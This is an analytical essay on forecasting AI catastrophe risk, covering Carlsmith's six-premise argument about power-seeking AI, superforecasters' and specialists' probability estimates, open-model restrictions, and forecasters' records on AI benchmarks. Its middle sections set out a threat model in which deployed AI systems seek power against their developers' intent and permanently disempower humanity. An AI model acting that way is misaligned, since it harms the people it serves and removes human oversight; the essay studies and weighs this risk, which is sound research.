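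The normal-technology view depends on forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so badly misaligned systems will fail early. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting systems would be able to do much of what Narayanan and Kapoor assume they can't. If the Project is right, defences designed for gradual change may not be ready in time.

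Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. The example is awkward for them because the 2% was a good reason to keep looking, even though it expressed what astronomers did not know. Forecasters have no model of AI comparable to the astronomers' model of orbits, which is a reason to distrust their estimates, but that reason applies to speculative and ordinary risks alike.

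*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI, calling the idea that it is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that slowing down AI development would weaken defenders while adversaries kept improving their attacks. This is some evidence that a policy can appeal to people with very different expectations, though the post's argument relies on a forecast about adversaries instead of one about AI.

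In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it.

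Narayanan and Kapoor argue for looking beyond alignment and restrictions on access because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Governments that share this expectation should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, while those that think they can prevent the spread have less reason to. Their recommendations therefore rely on a fairly specific forecast, however well Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier expectations have held up.

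### Restricting open models

Restricting open-weight models is a good test of whether a government can judge a burdensome measure without a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restrictions because the methods for building capable models are widely known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also argue that enforcement would become more intrusive as training got cheaper. They add that one flaw could affect many products if they all relied on the same few closed models, and that restrictions would let fewer outside researchers study how the models work.

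Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that holding back new capabilities for a while could give defenders time to prepare. They also say in *AI as Normal Technology* that promoting open models could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". If restrictions achieved nothing, a government could reject them without a probability of catastrophe, but because they may have some benefit, it must weigh that benefit against their drawbacks.

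One rule for making decisions without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is least bad. If restricting open models is a mistake, the country loses some competition, research and useful products, and may become more exposed to a flaw in one dominant model. If leaving them unrestricted is a mistake, the result could be an AI system that nobody can control. The rule therefore favours restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the opposite, which is reasonable if they think such a system is very unlikely or that restrictions would not prevent it, but both of those are judgments of probability.

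Requiring policy to be legitimate does not remove the need for these judgments either. Companies that release open models can reasonably demand an explanation from a government that stops them, and so can people who might die in an attack carried out with an open model if the government does nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unexplained number would satisfy neither group. A government could answer both by giving an estimate and the reasons for it, and explaining how much the policy would help.

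It can also turn the question round and ask how high the risk would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that restrictions on open models would cost $1 trillion by 2100 and that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the restrictions removed a share r of the risk, they would break even when:

Probability of catastrophe = 1 ÷ (100 × r)

The table compares the break-even probability with the XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

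| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | On the superforecasters' median | On the AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Just worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 10% | 10% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 2% | 50% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The same calculation shows why some resilience policies are easy to agree on. If screening DNA orders cost $10 billion over the period and removed 5% of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 0.2%, which is far below both groups' medians, so policymakers wouldn't need to know which group was right.

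The case for restricting open models depends largely on how much of the risk the restrictions would remove. Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument is that they would remove little of it, because they would gain only a few months. That argument does not require a probability of extinction, and forecasters can help test it by predicting how long open models will take to match a particular closed model. Organisers can score those predictions within a year or two. Estimating how much safer those months would make anyone is harder, as is estimating whether the restrictions would create new dangers by concentrating control of AI. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions would increase the overall risk, the restrictions would not be worth adopting even if they cost nothing, but to show this they would have to compare the risk removed with the risk added.

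If the restrictions would remove about a tenth of the risk, as in the middle row, the decision depends on whether the government believes the superforecasters or the AI experts.

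## The view that close argument about AI should outweigh general forecasters

Some people who study AI risk think a government should give superforecasters' numbers almost no weight. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues that people should make "basically no update" to their own views on the subject in response to superforecasters' views. He objects to taking probabilities from generalists, but not to probabilities themselves.

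### Larsen's four grounds for deference

Larsen gives four reasons to accept a conclusion from someone whose reasoning you can't fully check, and thinks superforecasters fail on all of them.

The person may have a good track record on the subject in question. The record must be on that subject because people who are reliable in their own field often have strange views outside it. Larsen thinks superforecasters have a bad record on AI, mainly because they underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. In an open contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, the leading entrants whom Larsen recognised all seemed to be specialists in AI risk. Larsen admitted this was a biased way of counting and did not know whether any superforecasters had entered.

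Larsen also sees reason to defer to someone whose profession weeds out people who are wrong. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs, but would defer much less to a philosopher or a sociologist. Becoming a superforecaster is a weaker filter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also works on AI scenarios, points out that superforecasters are mostly selected from the small number of people willing to make a hundred forecasts on a website. Lifland guesses, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify if they put in the time.

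Larsen's third reason is that the person keeps making correct arguments that change your mind. Larsen had talked to only a few superforecasters about AI and found them reasonable but not well informed. Their main argument was that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction. A former Metaculus employee who had questioned many professional forecasters reported that they often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

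Finally, the person may be honest and much more intelligent than you. Larsen thinks being a superforecaster is no better evidence of this than a perfect score on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

The claim about ignorance is the easiest to check, and it doesn't hold for all superforecasters. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, could summarise the other side's case well and still hardly changed their estimates. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the XPT, as saying he had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the subject experts he dealt with there. That could be because he knew a lot or because those experts knew little.

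Carlsmith, whose argument about AI appears below, raises a different problem with judging forecasters by their arguments. Two people may know the same considerations but weigh them differently. Good forecasters may be especially skilled at this weighing, which is hard to put into words. If so, their forecasts will be better than their written reasons suggest.

### Which questions suit a generalist

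Lifland thinks superforecasters' performance depends more on how specialised and complex a question is than on how soon it resolves, though many people assume they do best on questions that resolve soon. Deciding whether to fund a charity involves predicting what it will achieve, but most people would expect an experienced grantmaker to do this better than a superforecaster. Finding the best move in a chess game is also a kind of prediction, and a chess expert would easily beat a superforecaster at it. Lifland imagines a range from geopolitics to chess, and finds it very unclear where long-term questions about AI belong.

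In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Nuño Sempere wrote that even excellent forecasters are an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions. Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing what happens and adjusting, which they can't do with questions that take decades to resolve. They may also pick up habits that work only over short periods. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for questions about the next six months but may be wrong over the next fifty years, and a forecaster who follows it by intuition may not notice when it stops working.

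Predicting no change can earn a forecaster a good record for a long time. Suppose the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 2% a year. A forecaster who says 2% is right, but one who says 0% gets a better score in every year without a catastrophe. Over four years, the length of the IARPA tournament, the second forecaster has a 0.98⁴, or 92%, chance of finishing ahead. IARPA mostly avoided questions with probabilities so close to zero, so its tournament did little to encourage or correct this habit.

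Sempere adds that forecasting sites encourage shallow work. They reward people for answering many questions and pay little or nothing, so most forecasters are hobbyists who spend a short time on each question. Lifland guessed in 2022 that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI on Metaculus had done as much work as reading one long report on the risk. This criticism is fair for a public website, but much less so for the XPT, which lasted months.

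Sempere also worries that nobody's list of possible futures includes the right one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone, did not foresee the rise of large language models. This problem affects specialists at least as much as generalists. Sempere therefore warned against replacing forecasting with scenario planning, which "could be even worse" because it may assume more about the shape of the future and offer no way to discover that all the scenarios are wrong.

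### What specialists offer instead

People who distrust general forecasters mostly rely on long investigations, explicit models and scenarios. They value these partly for the numbers they produce, but more for the concepts and questions.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from past trends is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, but a poor one for tasks that it can't yet do. Since most of AI's future economic gains can be expected to come from tasks it can't yet do, a forecaster who only extrapolates is likely to underestimate its effects dramatically.

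The LessWrong post *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* describes forecasting as "evaluative" work, which is good for answering a question that someone has already chosen but not for working out which questions to ask. The post contrasts forecasting with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that describes, step by step, how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. A reader who had never considered competition with China or the automation of AI research comes away with new things to watch for. The post argues that the same prediction, stated only as a probability, would have meant little to most people.

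Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister during the pandemic, offers some support for this view. According to the post, he said that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative explanation of what was going on, not forecasts. An official who understands how a virus spreads can work out what might stop it, but a predicted number of cases does not provide that understanding.

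The post also admits that readers of a scenario still depend on someone else's judgment of what matters. A vivid story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Scenarios can help a government decide what questions to ask, but it still needs a way to estimate how likely the possible answers are. Joe Carlsmith tried to provide both the questions and the estimates by breaking the argument for AI risk into steps and assigning a probability to each.

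### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, published the report in 2021. Even critics treat it as a standard version of the argument. One of them, the philosopher David Thorstad, calls it "a leading formulation" in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, was concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The argument is that by 2070:

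1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
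6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will drastically reduce the value of humanity's future.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them are true. Carlsmith gave premise 2 only 80% because collections of specialised tools might do the work without planning anything. He gave 40% to premise 3, since developers may find it hard to control the goals of a system they don't understand, but ordinary testing should reveal many of the problems. He also gave 40% to premise 5, because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might well regain control after a disaster of that size.

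The product was about 5%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind, and putting low and high values into every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He said that these numbers should be "held very lightly", and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, the result is very sensitive to changes in them, even if a reader rejects none of the premises. If a reader lowers each probability by a quarter, the product falls from 5.1% to 0.9%. If a reader instead halves the doubt about each premise, so that 80% becomes 90% and 40% becomes 70%, the product rises to 29%.

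### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 to have its superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them gave probabilities independently in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports the medians. Each running product in the table is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

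| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

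The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to hold as Carlsmith did. These premises are that powerful planning systems would be feasible, in demand and much harder to build safely than unsafely. With the fourth premise included, the estimates were close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the difference between their final estimates came from premise 5, where Carlsmith's probability was eight times theirs.

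Superforecasters as a group expected AI to become powerful and hard to control, which doesn't fit the complaint that they fail to imagine this. They gave a 10% chance of a disaster costing more than $1 trillion, but thought people would almost certainly stop it from getting much worse. How governments and companies react to a crisis is closer to geopolitics than to chess on Lifland's range, so superforecasters' views on it deserve some weight. Larsen could reply that this assumes the AI will be weak enough for people's reactions to matter, and a specialist may know more about whether it will be.

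The last premise is partly ethical. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without human control could accept premise 5 and reject premise 6. Carlsmith was therefore less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the forecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% only raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

However, the superforecasters' answers on the individual premises can't be relied on too heavily. When asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, they gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians on the six premises. Some of this gap is expected, because medians can come from different people and needn't multiply to the median direct estimate. But one superforecaster's own six answers multiply to 0.007%, and that person's overall estimate was 5%. Between September and May, the group's direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the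 product of its medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%.

The review labelled ten of the original 21 superforecasters as AI experts. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% among the eight others who gave a single number. The samples are small and the estimates vary widely, with three of the ten experts giving 5% or more, but these results don't support the idea that superforecasters would raise their estimates if they understood the technology.

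### Whether six steps are the right way to cut it

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith's method made the risk look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask how humanity might reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint. Carlsmith lists six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, but one could equally list six things that must go right for people to be safe. If each of those had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 26%, leaving a 74% chance of failure.

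People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding more premises lowers the overall estimate. When they judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, for example if someone deploys a dangerous system that never looked attractive.

Carlsmith accepted that the six premises give a lower bound, but pointed out that some events do need many conditions, and that an argument with fewer steps may just leave them unstated. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because someone who has already reached an answer in six steps will probably reach the same one in three.

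Specialists who examined the argument closely disagreed widely. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects comments from twelve people, including philosophers, AI researchers and Lifland. Their overall risk estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, gave 65%. The median was about 3%, closer to the superforecasters' 1% than to Soares's or Kokotajlo's estimate. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so this median doesn't represent any profession, but a government that decided to follow close argument about AI would still have to decide which specialists to follow.

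### Who judges the arguments

One reply to Larsen was that the reasoning is circular, because Larsen has views about what good reasoning on AI looks like and treats superforecasters' disagreement with those views as evidence that superforecasters reason badly.

Larsen admitted to starting from personal views but denied that this was circular. Larsen argued that everybody has to use their own judgment to tell whether an argument is correct, and that good arguments are only one of the four grounds for deference. This defence is reasonable, but someone with a mistaken theory of AI could apply the third ground in good faith and would then dismiss the people who might correct it. Sempere noted that some pessimists about AI have no short-term predictions they are willing to bet on, so events can't correct them either. Of Larsen's four grounds, only the track record can be checked without first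 deciding who seems right.

Larsen also rejected the suggestion that detailed arguments make base rates obsolete. Larsen thought that most of the disagreement was about which base rate to use, and that AI was more like a new and more intelligent species than an ordinary technology.

Even a small probability that this comparison is right produces a substantial risk. Suppose the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 30% if AI is like a new species, and zero otherwise. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.38%, the XPT superforecasters' median, then gives the comparison a probability of 0.38 ÷ 30, or about 1.3%. The 30% is invented, and a sceptic could choose a much lower figure. But a superforecaster who accepts a figure near 30% must be almost certain that the comparison is wrong. The rarity of extinctions caused by past technologies can't justify that certainty, because the dispute is over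 whether AI is like those technologies.

Carlsmith, one of the critics, also gave the shared bias that Narayanan and Kapoor see in the AI safety community as a reason for doubt, since the friends and colleagues who discussed the report most were heavily selected for being worried. Larsen's remedy is for people to defer less and work out their own views, so that a mistake by one respected person doesn't spread. That helps if they start from different assumptions, but people who read the same essays and work in the same offices can make the same mistake without deferring to anyone.

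The same critic argued that demanding a record on exactly the right subject would rule out everyone. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what the technology can do, how governments regulate it and how quickly firms adopt it, and nobody has a proven record on all three. When there is no clear expert, people often decide to trust their own view more. The critic thought this was right to a small degree but greatly overdone, because the lack of a proven expert also counts against one's own view. The critic proposed starting from the superforecasters' estimates and moving towards those of specialists who had done better on AI, while considering how closely the questions they got right resemble questions about catastrophe.

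### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith's response to the review falls between the two positions. The superforecasters' written arguments did little to change Carlsmith's view, and Carlsmith was unsure how much to trust their numbers alone on long-term questions. Carlsmith's earlier estimate had also allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. But the low numbers from Good Judgment and the XPT, along with the modest growth that investors and academic economists seemed to expect from AI, made Carlsmith "somewhat more skeptical" of the original reasoning.

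Carlsmith gave a further reason that makes Larsen's position harder to hold. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made Carlsmith more confident in the argument, then low numbers must make Carlsmith less confident. The current estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Take someone who starts at 10%, thinks there is a 70% chance that the superforecasters will come out lower, and would move to 13% if they did not. The estimate after a low result must then be:

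(10% − 0.3 × 13%) ÷ 0.7 = 8.7%

The change is small because the result was expected. Larsen could justify no change at all only if superforecasters who put the risk at 50% would be equally unpersuasive. That position is consistent, but people who campaign on AI risk would find it hard not to mention a 50% forecast.

### Forecasters who are more worried

People other than superforecasters also have strong forecasting records. Samotsvety (2022), a group started by Lifland, Sempere and Misha Yagudin, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Eleven members gave forecasts, and the group dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest as odds. Most of the members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks.

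That is about 65 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but the questions differ, since an AI takeover need not kill everyone. A closer comparison uses forecasts that assume AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance of one from loss of control by 2200. That gap is roughly sixfold, and some of it may come from catastrophes that don't involve losing control.

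Shared background could explain part of the rest. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, so its members leaned towards effective altruism. The five who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining put the chance of a takeover at 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group, and the chance of a catastrophe given AGI at 23%, compared with 38%. Five people are too few to measure the effect well, and several had become more involved since joining. Even so, their 23% was almost four times Good Judgment's figure.

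Members of the group also disagreed with each other. Their estimates of the probability of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though they had studied the same report together. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* noted that Lifland alone had been about as accurate on Metaculus as the site's combined forecast, and expected the whole group to do considerably better. This is evidence of general forecasting skill, but superforecasters have good general records too.

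Lifland ranked the sources by how much weight to give them. People with good judgment who had spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith, came first, followed by Samotsvety, then superforecasters, then AI experts who had good judgment but had thought less about the risk. Lifland admitted to possible bias in placing Samotsvety above the superforecasters and was least sure where the AI experts belonged. The order sensibly gives more weight to both forecasting skill and time spent on the subject, but Lifland relied on personal experience to choose between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. A government without that experience would need to compare how well the two groups had predicted developments in AI.

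## How forecasters have done on questions about AI

Several of the 38 XPT questions with known answers by mid-2025 were about AI. Superforecasters and domain experts had both expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress more. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given the actual outcomes in 2022.

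| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance in the leading contest for secondary-school students, which AI achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
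| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. The experts did not do well either, since on average they gave these results only a one in four chance.

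Earlier contests had produced similar results. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the actual scores were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

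The XPT's participants also seem to have underestimated growth in AI investment. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with those the research group Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts (including specialists in other risks) expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. Epoch AI's range is an estimate, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a scored question, but it suggests one reason the forecasts of AI's abilities were too low.

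### Equal accuracy overall

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The questions also covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both these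 questions and the AI tests, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

Superforecasters and experts spent up to four months on the tournament, but as individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the rules are hard to beat on both. The "no change" rule would have been a poor guide to AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

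The participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat extrapolating the trend.

### Forecasts of capabilities in 2025

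People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark results over the next year. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, got usable answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had found it through social media or a newsletter, and many worked in AI but had five years' experience or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were much more like the AI safety community than like the XPT's superforecasters.

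Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
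| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, and the respondents were fairly well calibrated. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of including the answer, and about 81% of those ranges did include it, averaged over the five benchmarks.

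The FrontierMath result was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The larger group who answered afterwards tended to forecast slightly too high, and combining their forecasts with the earlier ones, which were much too low, produced the overall median of 40%.

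The worst miss was on Cybench. Judging by the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, some did not extend the existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies not to disclose high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group may have understood the technology well enough but misjudged what the companies would disclose.

Several well-known specialists in AI risk did well overall. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that, of the 413 people on the leaderboard, the project's own Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen is the researcher who would give superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight, and these placings are some support for looking to specialists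 instead. But only ten of the eleven questions could be scored, and half of those were about benchmarks that tend to rise together. A forecaster who happened to be right about the general pace of progress in 2025 would have gained on most of the benchmark questions. With so few questions, it is hard to say whether third place reflects more skill than 41st.

### Forecasts of capabilities in 2026

The most systematic record now comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff. LEAP's questions cover subjects such as hiring, company valuations and data centres. Most won't resolve for years, but some early ones have.

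In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. On this reading, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could already solve, and progress was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The forecast was still badly wrong, because the experts had expected a single model to need another five years to solve five.

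Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and others with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concluded that forecasts by superforecasters and the public were the furthest below the outcomes. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

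Todd's forecasts were among the more bullish on the panel, yet two of them were much too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but reports that the actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

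The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can do by how long they would take a skilled person, were also too low. Most panellists thought that by the end of 2026 AI would do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and AI passed that mark in April. Todd had forecast six hours.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be much closer to a high score than it looks. Both mistakes are fairly easy to correct, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate.

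Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

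Even people who had done well in 2025 soon underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, predicting that by the end of the year AI would score around 80% on FrontierMath and complete 24-hour software tasks with 50% reliability. By early March Cotra thought the software forecast was clearly too conservative.

Cotra had also listed five practical tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, and reviewed them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's mathematical Olympiad. It had also proved enough open conjectures that Cotra's prediction about research mathematics looked "beaten in spirit", though it might not yet be able to write up a paper unaided. But AI was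 far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra could not find a clear case of it organising even a child's birthday party. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule.

These mid-course reviews make forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they are. If a model scores 40% in 2025, we know at once that a forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was too low, but we can't say that a forecast of 99% was too high until the deadline. Some of the unresolved forecasts will turn out to be too high. This can't explain the XPT's results or those for 2025, because they cover questions whose dates have passed. The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey, which closed in January, should give a fairer picture of this year once its questions resolve.

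Superforecasters have not been the most cautious group on every question. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, participants forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, answers discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting by July that the best AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the systems are not being compared with humans' current performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the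 objection is reasonable. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the other groups did on the task they know best, which fits the view that their low forecasts elsewhere come partly from unfamiliarity with AI.

### Revenue and everyday use

The 2025 survey is evidence against the common claim that forecasters underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate how useful it will be. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges included it. Cotra, who had been slightly too optimistic about most of the benchmarks, predicted $17 billion.

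Part of the error came from the survey's materials, which put revenue at $4.7 billion when the survey opened. That number relied on an old report for OpenAI's revenue, and Epoch AI thinks $6.4 billion is closer. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because forecasters underestimated growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

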